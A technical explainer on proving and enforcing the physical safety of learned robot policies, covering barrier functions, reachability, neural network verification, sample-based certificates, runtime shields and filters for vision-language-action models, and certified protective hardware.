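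## Proving safety with a formal certificate

A formal certificate can support a safety claim before the robot has moved, whereas Waymo needed 271.3 million miles to establish its low rate of serious injuries. The certificate is usually a function of the robot's state whose properties imply that no state in a given set leads to harm. For a robot that brakes for a person, a few lines of algebra cover every combination of speed and distance. But the proof needs equations for how the robot and its surroundings move, and the computation required to check it grows steeply with the number of variables. Certificates built from samples avoid much of that computation, but they need at least about 300,000 samples to support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 tries at 95% confidence.

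### The barrier conditions

The state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. A model f gives the next state, f(x, u), when the robot takes action u in state x. The designer declares some states unsafe, such as those in which the moving robot touches a person.

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give two conditions for it:

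1. In every unsafe state, h(x) < 0.
2. In every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some action u gives h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x), where α is a constant above 0 and at most 1.

When h(x) is at least zero, so is (1 − α) · h(x), so the second condition guarantees that the robot has an action leading to another state where h is at least zero. The condition applies again in that state, so a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 and always takes such an action never reaches an unsafe state. The designer only has to check a single step, but must do so for every state with h ≥ 0.

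The constant α limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. With α at 0.1, h can shrink by at most 10% per step.

The distance to the nearest person usually fails as a barrier function because a collision can become unavoidable before the robot touches anyone. Tan and colleagues give the example of a fast car on a slippery road that will hit an obstacle however hard it brakes. They call such states irrecoverable, and a valid barrier function has to be negative in those states too.

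### Braking for a person

The hospital robot drives at speed v towards a person who stands still at distance d. When the robot decides to brake, nothing happens for a delay of τ seconds, and then it slows by b metres per second every second. It travels vτ during the delay and v²/(2b) while braking, so the distance left after an emergency stop is

h = d − vτ − v²/(2b).

At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 3 m/s², the robot covers 0.3 m during the delay and 0.375 m while braking. It therefore needs a gap of at least 0.675 m to stop before hitting a person. If the gap is only 0.6 m when the brake command comes, the robot will still be moving at 0.67 m/s when it reaches the person.

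To prove that full braking keeps h from becoming negative, the formula has to account for the part of the delay that has already passed. Let r be the remaining delay. It equals τ until the robot decides to brake and then counts down to zero. With r in place of τ,

h = d − vr − v²/(2b).

During the delay, the speed is constant. Both d and vr shrink by v metres per second, so h does not change. Once the brakes act, r is zero and the speed changes at the rate −b, so

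dh/dt = −v − (v/b) · (−b) = −v + v = 0.

So h stays constant until the robot stops, when v is zero and h equals d. If h was at least zero when the robot decided to brake, the robot stops before it runs into the person. The argument doesn't depend on a particular speed or distance, so it covers infinitely many states.

Until the robot brakes, h falls by v metres per second. A robot that makes ten decisions a second at 1.5 m/s loses 0.15 m between decisions, so it has to brake once h is below 0.15 m, when another step would take h below zero. With α at 0.2, h can fall by at most 20% per step, so the robot has to slow down earlier, once h is below 0.75 m.

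People in corridors also walk. If the person may approach at any speed up to w, the barrier function becomes

h = d − (v + w)r − v²/(2b) − wv/b.

The same calculation shows that h never decreases during full braking, whatever the person does within that limit. If w is 1.5 m/s, the required gap grows from 0.675 m to 1.725 m. The person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped, so the proof rules out only being struck by a moving robot.

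This proves that a safe action exists, but a learned policy may not take it. The engineer can either prove that the policy always satisfies the barrier condition or use h to override the policy while the robot runs.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The braking formula comes from school physics, but a robot arm's stopping distance depends on its pose, its load and the speed of every joint, so there may be no simple formula for h. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing h. It finds every state from which harm can no longer be avoided.

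Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the current gap between robot and person. The method computes V(x), the smallest margin that will occur from x onwards if the robot acts as safely as possible. In discrete time,

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The smallest future margin is the smaller of the margin now and the smallest margin after the best next action. If people or other disturbances can affect the next state, the formula uses the worst disturbance for each action. States with V below zero are unsafe or irrecoverable, and all other states are safe if the robot acts correctly. No barrier function can certify a larger set. For the braking robot, V has the same formula as h because the gap is smallest at the end of an emergency stop. The critic in ShieldVLA estimates the same kind of quantity from images, but its estimate doesn't prove that a state is safe.

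The usual method stores V on a grid of states. The computer starts with V equal to ℓ and applies the formula repeatedly at every grid point until the values stop changing. With 100 grid values per variable, a grid for n variables has 100ⁿ points.

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory at 4 bytes per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gap and speed | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 4 | Cart balancing a pole | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
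| 6 | Position and velocity of a drone | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 10 | Arm with seven joint angles and the position of its hand | 10²⁰ | 400 million terabytes |
| 14 | Angles and speeds of seven joints | 10²⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ terabytes |

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, call the method impractical for high-dimensional systems for this reason. Adding one walking person to the model takes four more variables, two for position and two for velocity, which multiplies the grid by 100 million.

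A neural network can approximate V without a grid. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, but notes that the learning error may have no limit, so that version has no formal guarantee.

### Verifying a neural network

To prove that a policy π is safe, an engineer has to show that h(f(x, π(x))) ≥ 0 for every state x with h(x) ≥ 0. Running the network gives its output for only one state at a time, but a neural network verifier can handle a whole region of inputs at once. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each output.

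A very small network illustrates the method. Its input x, between 0 and 1, is the robot's speed as a fraction of the maximum. It has two units,

a = max(0, x) and c = max(0, x − 0.5),

and its output is y = 0.3 + a − c. Let y be the amount by which the network brakes harder than the barrier condition requires. The engineer wants to prove that y is never negative.

Over the whole input range, a lies between 0 and 1 and c between 0 and 0.5. The lowest conceivable output is 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the first attempt proves nothing. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest a with the largest c, and no single speed produces both. The verifier therefore splits the input range in two:

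- For x from 0 to 0.5, c is always 0, so y is at least 0.3.
- For x from 0.5 to 1, a is at least 0.5 and c at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.3.

The two halves cover every speed, which completes the proof. If the network were faulty, the verifier might instead find a speed at which y is negative. That speed is a counterexample, and the engineer can run the network on it to confirm the fault. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it splits again. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which is evidence of neither safety nor danger.

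Splitting has the same weakness as the grid, since cutting each of ten inputs into ten ranges gives ten billion regions. Some verifiers instead split on whether each unit is above or below its threshold, which gives up to 2ᵐ cases for m undecided units. Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed by tracking how units depend on one another, such as a and c both rising with x. In the worst case, the number of splits still grows exponentially.

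Once the verifier has a range for the action, it puts that range into the model f and checks h over all the resulting states. With a barrier function, it only has to do this for one step. Otherwise it would have to repeat the check for every step of the task. Each range includes some states that the robot can't reach, and these errors would build up until the ranges were too wide to prove anything.

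### Certificates that come from training

Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. The training algorithm penalises the network at every sampled state where it breaks one of the two conditions. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole region. If they hold, the proof is valid no matter how the network was trained.

If the verifier finds a counterexample, the developer adds that state to the training data, usually with nearby states, then retrains the certificate and repeats the check. The process ends when the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain. It may also go on indefinitely, because correcting one state can break the conditions in another or because the policy is unsafe somewhere in the region. The developer can then certify a smaller region or retrain the policy along with the certificate.

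Tan and colleagues derive a barrier function from ordinary reinforcement learning. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each safe step, and the episode ends when it enters an unsafe state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best possible total is 100 from a state where the robot can stay safe forever. If harm is unavoidable within ten steps, the total is at most 9.6. A threshold of about 55 separates the two groups, provided the learned totals are wrong by no more than 45 in every state.

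They tested this on CartPole, a simulation with four state variables in which a cart balances a pole. In one version, the policy scored an average of 493 out of 500, but the barrier conditions held in only 48% of sampled states. In another, it scored 500 and the conditions held in 75%. Further changes to the training raised that percentage, but the experiment shows that a policy can perform almost perfectly while its learned certificate is badly wrong.

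The first version classified 77% of sampled states as safe, and the second only 48%. A developer can always make a certificate easier to prove by certifying fewer states. In the extreme case, a function that is negative everywhere satisfies both conditions but certifies no states as safe. A certificate is useful only if its safe set includes the states the robot needs to do its work.

Checking more samples can expose a faulty certificate, but it can't prove that one is valid. He, Shi and colleagues show that if the learned function breaks its conditions by at most ε anywhere, adding a safety margin of 2ε/α restores the guarantee. If ε is one centimetre and α is 0.1, the margin is 20 centimetres. But someone still has to use a verifier or a statistical estimate to establish that the error doesn't exceed ε anywhere.

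### POLICEd RL

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) makes the check easier by restricting the shape of the policy near an unsafe region. The method applies when the region lies behind a flat boundary, such as a maximum joint speed. The designer defines a buffer in front of the boundary, wide enough that the robot can't cross it in one time step. Inside the buffer, the network has to be affine, which means each output is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Elsewhere it can take any shape.

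An affine function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so an upper bound that holds at every corner holds throughout the box. The robot's motion is not exactly affine, so the proof needs an error term. Let ε be the largest difference, anywhere in the buffer, between the speed at which the robot approaches the boundary and an affine approximation of that speed. If the true speed is at most −2ε at every corner, the approximation is at most −ε at every corner, and therefore throughout the buffer. The true speed is then at most zero throughout the buffer, so the robot can't get closer to the boundary or cross it.

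The method treats the robot as a black box, which means the developer can observe its motions but doesn't need its equations. It does assume that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. After training, the policy runs as fast as an ordinary network.

In the main experiment, a simulated arm with seven joints and ten state variables had to reach a target without entering a forbidden block of space. Each trained policy ran for 500 episodes.

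| Method | No violation | Reached the target without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 100% | 93.4% |
| CPO | 89.9% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Barrier, with a learned certificate | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| TD3, an ordinary algorithm, with a penalty | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| POLICEd RL without a penalty | 41.6% | 41.6% |

POLICEd RL needed about 150,000 simulated training steps, compared with about 250,000 for PPO-Barrier and an average of 4 million for CPO. The affine buffer makes safety easy to check but does not guarantee it. Without a penalty for violations, the policy entered the forbidden block in most episodes even though it had the required shape (last row of the table).

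Running 500 episodes without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.6%. A claim of less than one failure in 100,000 tries would have to rest on the proof, which depends on ε and the width of the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues estimated both from randomly sampled motions, and they acknowledge that the guarantee fails if their estimate of ε is too low. The largest error may occur in a rare combination of joint angles, which random sampling could miss just as testing could miss a rare failure.

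The number of corners also doubles with each added state variable. A box has 16 corners in four dimensions, 1,024 in ten and about a billion in 30.

The theorem is also practical only for quantities that the robot's action changes at once. Braking changes a robot's speed immediately but changes its distance to a person only through the speed, so the theorem can't protect a boundary set by distance alone. The barrier function h solves this problem by including speed, but its v² term makes the boundary curved, and the method needs a straight one. If the brakes act without delay, an engineer could use the straight boundary d = 0.5v for speeds up to 1.5 m/s. Full braking never takes the robot across it, but the required gap at top speed doubles from 0.375 m to 0.75 m.

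The pendulum experiment in the same paper has this limit too. The proof covers how fast the pole rotates while it leans by 0.1 to 0.2 radians, but not how far it leans. In tests, the policy kept the lean below 0.2 radians from more starting states than an ordinary policy did.

### Certificates built from samples

Goodall and Belardinelli distinguish hard guarantees, which hold in every case that meets their assumptions, from probabilistic ones, which allow a stated chance of failure. A hard guarantee needs strong prior knowledge, such as the exact equations of motion. Developers rarely have that for a robot that folds towels or works among people, so many build certificates from sampled data. The resulting barrier function has the same form as any other, but it supports only a statistical claim.

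*The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) describes a general way to do this. A barrier function has to satisfy a condition in infinitely many states. The designer draws N situations at random, requires the condition to hold only in those, and chooses the function's parameters to meet that requirement. According to *On the computational complexity and generalization properties of multi-stage and recursive scenario programs* (2014), the condition then holds, with the chosen confidence, in all situations from the same distribution except a set with a total probability of at most ε. The theory doesn't identify those exceptions, and they may include the most dangerous situations.

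For convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives a sufficient number of samples as

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + k).

Here k is the number of parameters and 1 − β is the confidence level. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives the same formula. With ten parameters, ε at one in 100,000 and β at one in a million,

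N ≥ 200,000 × (13.8 + 10) ≈ 4.8 million.

If each sample is a one-minute task on a real robot, collecting them takes one robot nine years.

This formula is convenient but cautious. A sharper version, which Prashant and Easwaran use in a more general form that tolerates some violations, requires

Σ (from i = 0 to k − 1) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β.

With a single parameter, only the first term remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. That is the zero-failure formula.

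| Parameters | Confidence | Samples, sharper formula | Samples, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299,572 | 0.80 million |
| 1 | 99.9999% | 1.38 million | 2.96 million |
| 10 | 95% | 1.57 million | 2.60 million |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 3.27 million | 4.76 million |

Extra parameters require more samples because the designer uses the same data to construct the certificate and to judge it. A certificate with more parameters can fit the sampled situations more closely while still failing in others. If the designer fixes the certificate first and then tests it on fresh samples, the number of parameters no longer affects how many samples are needed. The test takes 1.38 million samples at the higher confidence level, or 299,572 at 95%.

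That approach is particularly useful for neural networks, which have thousands of parameters and lead to non-convex problems. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to such problems. *Margin theory* gives another bound, which can require fewer samples than the standard one when there are many parameters. But the number of samples it requires grows with the square of 1/ε, which makes it unattractive for very small failure rates. In the paper's example with ε at 3%, it requires fewer samples than the standard bound only when there are at least 573 parameters.

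What ε measures also depends on whether each sample is a single state or a whole task. If the samples are single states, ε is a failure rate per decision. With ε at one in 100,000, a robot that makes 600 decisions in a one-minute task could break the condition in up to 0.6% of tasks, even if the states it visits follow the sampled distribution. Limiting failures to one in 100,000 tasks would require an ε of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, for which the simple formula gives 2.9 billion samples. Sampling whole tasks avoids this conversion, but each sample requires a full run.

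Prashant and Easwaran sample whole runs of a simulated robot. Their method compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and fits a linear barrier function to those numbers. They used 1,000 runs and a confidence level of 99.9%. With these settings, the theorem gives a bound of 0.69% even with one parameter and no violations, which is 690 times the five-nines limit. They calculated their published bounds with a simplified formula that appears to lack a term, because it gives a bound of zero in the same case. A safety claim based on this method should use a bound calculated from the theorem itself.

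*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with reachability. A neural network is trained to predict the robot's motion, and a technique called conformal prediction puts an error range around each prediction. The width of the range is roughly the (1 − α) quantile of n recorded errors, where α is now the permitted chance that a new error falls outside the range. A reachability calculation then checks whether every state within the ranges is safe for a fixed number of steps.

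This method needs no equations and works even if the robot's motion is partly random. But conformal prediction needs at least 99,999 recorded runs to lower the chance of a miss to one in 100,000. With exactly that many, the range has to be as wide as the largest error in the data. The one-in-100,000 chance is also an average over possible sets of recordings, so the range from a particular set may miss more often. Being 95% sure that a particular range misses no more than once in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 recorded runs.

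### The gap to vision-language-action models

Recent methods weaken the assumptions about how the robot moves, but they usually give up a hard guarantee in return.

| Work | Simulated systems | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouvier and colleagues | Pendulum (4 variables), arm (10 variables) | Deterministic motion, correct ε | No crossing of one boundary through the buffer |
| He, Shi and colleagues | Vehicles | Deterministic motion, known limit on learning error | Every state in the certified set |
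| Ma and colleagues | Cart and pole, lane following, drone, navigation | Recorded runs represent new ones | Stated probability, for a limited number of steps |
| Prashant and Easwaran | Cart and pole, legged robot | Sampled runs represent deployment | Stated probability |

A vision-language-action model is far larger than any of these systems. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If a verifier treated each number as a variable and halved each one's range once, the number of regions would have more than 45,000 digits. The model can also have billions of parameters, and every layer widens the ranges the verifier calculates.

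Other obstacles would remain even with faster computers. To prove that the model brakes for people, an engineer has to define the set of all images the camera might produce when a person is too close. Nobody has a formula for that set, which includes images of people in white coats, people behind trolleys and people who have fallen. A verifier can sometimes prove that small changes to the pixels of one photograph don't alter a network's output, but it needs a new proof for each photograph. The barrier condition also needs a model of the next state, so the engineer would have to describe how the camera image changes after each action.

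Sample-based certificates can handle images, as Prashant and Easwaran show, because they don't require a description of every possible picture. But certifying a failure rate below one in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of samples, which must be representative of deployment. For a hard guarantee, an engineer can instead certify something much smaller, such as a braking controller that reads a distance sensor and can override the vision-language-action model.

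## Guarding an unverified policy while it runs

A braking controller that reads a distance sensor is simple enough to verify, even if the policy it overrides has billions of parameters. With such a guard, safety depends mostly on whether the guard detects danger in time and still has a safe action available. On a simulated navigation task with known physics, a guard prevented every collision. Guards for vision-language-action models have to locate obstacles with cameras, and collisions still occurred in 22% to 31% of simulated episodes with an early one.

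### The Simplex architecture

Engineers protected complicated controllers this way long before robots learned from data. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an advanced controller runs the machine while a simple, verified controller is ready to take over. A decision module checks the machine's state at every step and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover.

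In the hospital robot, the learned policy would be the advanced controller and full braking would be the simple one. The decision module would measure the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, then calculate the barrier function h, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At the robot's top speed of 1.5 m/s, the module would brake once h fell below 0.15 m.

The engineer has to verify the decision module, the brakes and the distance sensor, but not the policy. The proof for the guard therefore stays valid after each policy update, whereas failure testing has to start again. An update can still change how often the guard has to act, and the guard could fail on any of those occasions.

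### Shields

A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes how to generate a shield automatically from a rule such as "never collide", written in temporal logic. If the policy's proposed action would break the rule, the shield substitutes one that doesn't. For example, if there is an obstacle on the left, it might replace "turn left" with "turn right".

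Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies on each of two simulated tasks and examined the five best for each. In Particle World, an agent has to reach a target on a flat surface without hitting obstacles. The five policies succeeded in 91% to 97% of trials, and none collided in 100 random trials. Yet a neural network verifier found inputs on which each would behave unsafely.

In further runs, the five policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% without a shield and zero with one. If those are rates per trial, even the worst policy had a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision when unshielded. The zero rate with the shield follows from a proof, which is stronger support than a count of trials. But the proof requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, and a rule that covers everything the designer wants to prevent.

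The shield was also slow because it had to check every action, though it changed only 5% to 11% of them. Computing time rose to between 31 and 40 times that of the policy alone. Corsi and colleagues reduced the computing time by combining shielding with verification. Before deployment, an algorithm divides the possible inputs into regions and uses samples to estimate which are safe. A verifier then checks the regions that look safe. When the policy runs, the shield stays off in regions where the verifier has proved that the policy behaves correctly.

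The verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, and the computing time fell to 13 to 22 times that of the policy alone. On the other task, in which a robot navigates without a map, computing time fell from 4.4–4.8 times that of the policy alone to 1.5–3.6 times. However, the researchers skipped formal verification on that task to save time, so the decision to turn the shield off there rests on sampled estimates, which can miss rare unsafe inputs.

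### Predictive shielding

A shield that engineers build in advance has to cover every state and every arrangement of obstacles, so its size grows as steeply as a reachability grid. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, checks only the state the robot is in. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the policy's proposed action for one step.
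2. From the resulting state, it simulates a backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the backup reaches a state in which it can keep the robot safe indefinitely, without passing through an unsafe state, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1.5 m/s toward a person standing still 0.75 m away. It needs 0.675 m to stop, so it can still avoid a collision by braking now. If the policy proposes another 0.1 seconds at full speed, the gap would shrink to 0.6 m and the simulated stop would end in a collision. The program therefore rejects the proposal and brakes.

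The proof works by induction. The robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and the program allows an action only if it leads to another such state. If the program rejects an action, the backup can still keep the robot safe, because the program checked this before allowing the previous action.

The backup has two parts, one that brings the robot to rest and one that keeps it there. The part that brings it to rest can be a learned policy, because the program tests it in simulation every time. A poor policy makes the robot stop more often but doesn't make it unsafe. If the simulation takes too long, the program can treat the check as failed and use the backup.

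Bastani assumes that the program has an exact model of the robot's motion, that the motion involves no randomness and that perception is accurate. The assumption about motion fails when people are walking around. In a hospital, the simulation would have to include the worst movement a person could make while the robot is stopping, as the version of h for walking people does.

### The barrier-function filter

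A guard that can only choose between the policy's action and full braking interrupts the task more than it needs to. A barrier-function filter changes the action as little as possible. It solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x).

Here u_policy is the action the policy proposes and u is the action the robot carries out. The constraint is the barrier condition from the previous section, which limits how much h may decrease in one step. If the proposed action already satisfies this condition, the filter leaves the action unchanged.

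Take the braking robot again, but let the brakes act without delay, so that h = d − v²/(2b). The robot moves at 1.5 m/s towards a person 0.875 m away and can brake at up to 3 m/s². It needs 0.375 m to stop, so h is 0.5 m. With α at 0.2, h must be at least 0.4 m after the next step of 0.1 seconds. If the robot brakes at a metres per second squared during that step, the new value is

h = 0.35 + 0.055a − 0.00167a².

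The policy's proposed action keeps the speed constant, so a is zero and h would fall to 0.35 m, below the 0.4 m that the condition requires. The smallest a that gives an h of 0.4 m is about 0.94 m/s², so the filter brakes at that rate and the robot slows to 1.41 m/s. Full braking would also satisfy the condition, but it is further from the proposed action. If the proposed action had been to brake at 2 m/s², the filter would not have changed it.

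Sometimes no action satisfies the condition. If somebody steps out of a doorway 0.3 m ahead, h is −0.075 m, and full braking can only keep h from falling further. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does then, and full braking is the obvious choice.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one object most likely to get in the robot's way. A detector locates it in the image, depth cameras measure its position, and the program encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function indicates whether a flat plane separates the two ellipsoids, and the filter adjusts the model's actions to keep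 them apart. This adjustment takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

The researchers tested AEGIS on 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, with an obstacle either near the target object or in the arm's path. They ran 50 episodes of each of the 32 combinations, 1,600 in total. AEGIS reduced collisions from 83% of episodes to 31%. It also raised task success from 58% to 68%, because the arm less often knocked over objects that then blocked it. When the arm could move the gripper but not rotate it, 22% of episodes still had a collision.

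*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) retests AEGIS and develops a filter that guards the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and tracks the obstacle if it moves. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision.

| Test | No filter | AEGIS | Wrist and forearm guarded too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, no rotation | 81.3% | 22.1% | – |
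| Hu and colleagues, all movements | 82.9% | 31.1% | – |
| Agarwal, fixed obstacles | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.0% |
| Agarwal, average of six motion patterns | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Same six patterns, counting only episodes with robot contact | 53.9% | 23.6% | 13.2% |

Most of these collisions are minor. Except in the last row, Agarwal counts an episode as a collision if the obstacle shifts by more than about a millimetre, even if the robot never touches it. On a real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The improvement is large, but with so few episodes, the 95% upper bound on the contact rate with the filter is still 42%.

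AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided the system picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as naming the wrong object or misjudging its position. AEGIS also discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the object's centre to remove stray readings, but this can cut off part of the real object. Other collisions involve parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard.

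Better perception alone would not solve the problem. For one of the motion patterns, Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and position, and collisions fell only from 22.4% to 18.4%. The elbow and upper arm were still unguarded, and the filter only approximates how the rest of the arm moves when the gripper does. If no action satisfies the constraints, the program runs the policy's original action, so the robot loses protection when it most needs it. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and claims no guarantee for the complete system.

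Filtering can also leave the task unfinished. With fixed obstacles, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but didn't complete the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm. Hu and colleagues observed that their filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

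### Detecting novelty and failure

A barrier function needs a formula that defines danger, and many failures have no such formula. Developers can instead monitor the robot for signs that something is going wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents two such monitors that need no examples of failure. One compares the overlapping parts of the policy's successive action plans, since a policy that keeps changing its plan is probably behaving erratically. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress on the task.

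A monitor of this kind produces a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The developer can use conformal prediction to set the threshold from M recorded successful runs. The method takes the highest score from each run. To limit false alarms to a share δ of successful runs, it sets the threshold at the k-th smallest of these M scores, where k is (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

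With 99 recorded runs and δ at 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This symmetry between old and new runs is called exchangeability.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states a guarantee of this type, which limits only false alarms. If failed runs produced the same scores as successful ones, the detector would meet the guarantee and still miss 95% of failures. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails when conditions change. If the robot moves to a hospital with darker corridors, the scores may rise for every delivery, or a new kind of failure may leave them low.

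Published detectors mostly use loose thresholds. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 90% quantile, so it raises an alarm in roughly one of ten successful runs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the small correction that makes the bound exact and describes its error level as approximate. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 successful runs would take at least 999 recorded successes. A detector must also raise the alarm early enough to stop the robot before it strikes someone.

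### The cost of missed and false alarms

Let p be the failure rate of the policy without a guard, and m the share of those failures that the guard misses or catches too late. Let a be the share of tasks in which the guard takes over needlessly, and s the chance that such a takeover itself causes the declared failure. The failure rate with the guard is then about

p · m + a · s.

If needless takeovers are harmless, s is zero and only p · m matters. The table shows how good the guard must be to reach five nines, and how many of the policy's dangerous mistakes it must catch in a row to demonstrate this at 95% confidence.

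| Policy alone fails once in | Largest share the guard may miss | Dangerous mistakes to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 100 tasks | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1,000 tasks | 1% | 299 |
| 10,000 tasks | 10% | 29 |

A guard has to be tested on mistakes the policy would really make, because an accurate guard can still miss the same things as the policy. Suppose a guard detects 99.9% of people, but both it and the policy miss people lying on the floor. If the policy alone would strike somebody in one of 1,000 deliveries, and half of those strikes would involve people on the floor, the guarded robot would still strike somebody in about one of 2,000. Multiplying the policy's strike rate by the guard's 0.1% miss rate would wrongly give one in a million.

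False alarms waste time even if they are harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a robot that makes one delivery a minute stops needlessly about 14 times a day. If the policy alone fails once in 1,000 deliveries, only about 9% of the alarms are real. Staff who mostly deal with false alarms will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which makes the guard miss more failures.

The false-alarm rate must also be specified as per check or per run. A detector that checks ten times a second makes 600 checks in a one-minute delivery. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 45% of deliveries would have at least one. The conformal method avoids this by using the highest score of each run.

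False alarms are a safety problem when a takeover can cause harm. If 1% of deliveries end in a needless stop and one in 1,000 of those stops injures someone, false alarms alone cause one injury in 100,000 deliveries, which uses up the whole five-nines allowance even if the guard detects every real danger.

### Certified protective functions

Factories already use guards that don't depend on how the policy works. A protective function might limit the arm's speed or stop the arm when someone comes too close. ISO 10218 sets safety requirements for industrial robots, and ISO 13849 covers the parts of a control system that carry out protective functions. A manufacturer can have those functions certified and let an uncertified learned policy choose movements within their limits.

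Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) reports that the company's arm has 47 safety functions, all at performance level d. The arm detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. The company advertises its "Physical AI", but it describes the certification as covering the arm and its safety functions and does not mention a learned policy.

Other guards work from outside the robot. Sensory Robotics sells a certified system that monitors the space around an existing industrial robot, slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it if they get too close, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026).

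A protective function at performance level d may have up to one dangerous failure per million hours. At that rate, if a daily self-test finds each fault, the function is out of order for an average of 12 hours per fault, or about 0.0012% of the time. If the policy would otherwise strike somebody once in 1,000 deliveries, these failures would lead to about one strike in 83 million deliveries. A strike is much more likely in a situation that the working function doesn't cover, such as a person lying below the sensor's field of view.

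A guard also has to keep working when the policy's computer crashes. In June 2026, the chip company NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for this purpose. NVIDIA says a safety processor with its own power, clocks and connections monitors the main computer, which runs the AI software. One configuration also runs the AI and safety software in separate virtual machines, and external cameras can extend what the robot perceives.

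Complete separation may not be practical. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished, NVIDIA's Amit Goel said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. A fault in one could affect the other through any connection between them.

At launch, the software was in early access, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the main components for certification readiness, according to NVIDIA (2026). Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was the first company to adopt Halos.

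Standards for learned components are still being written. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, according to the German standards institute DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, is listed by Serbia's standards institute as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

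ISO/IEC's earlier technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the same uses but describes methods without setting requirements. NVIDIA says it leads the work on TS 22440, and Agility says it contributes. Both companies sell products that the specification would cover.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power makes most robot arms safe, but a humanoid may fall over. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and a safety engineer warned in Mint that one could "fall over and crush you". The manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids.

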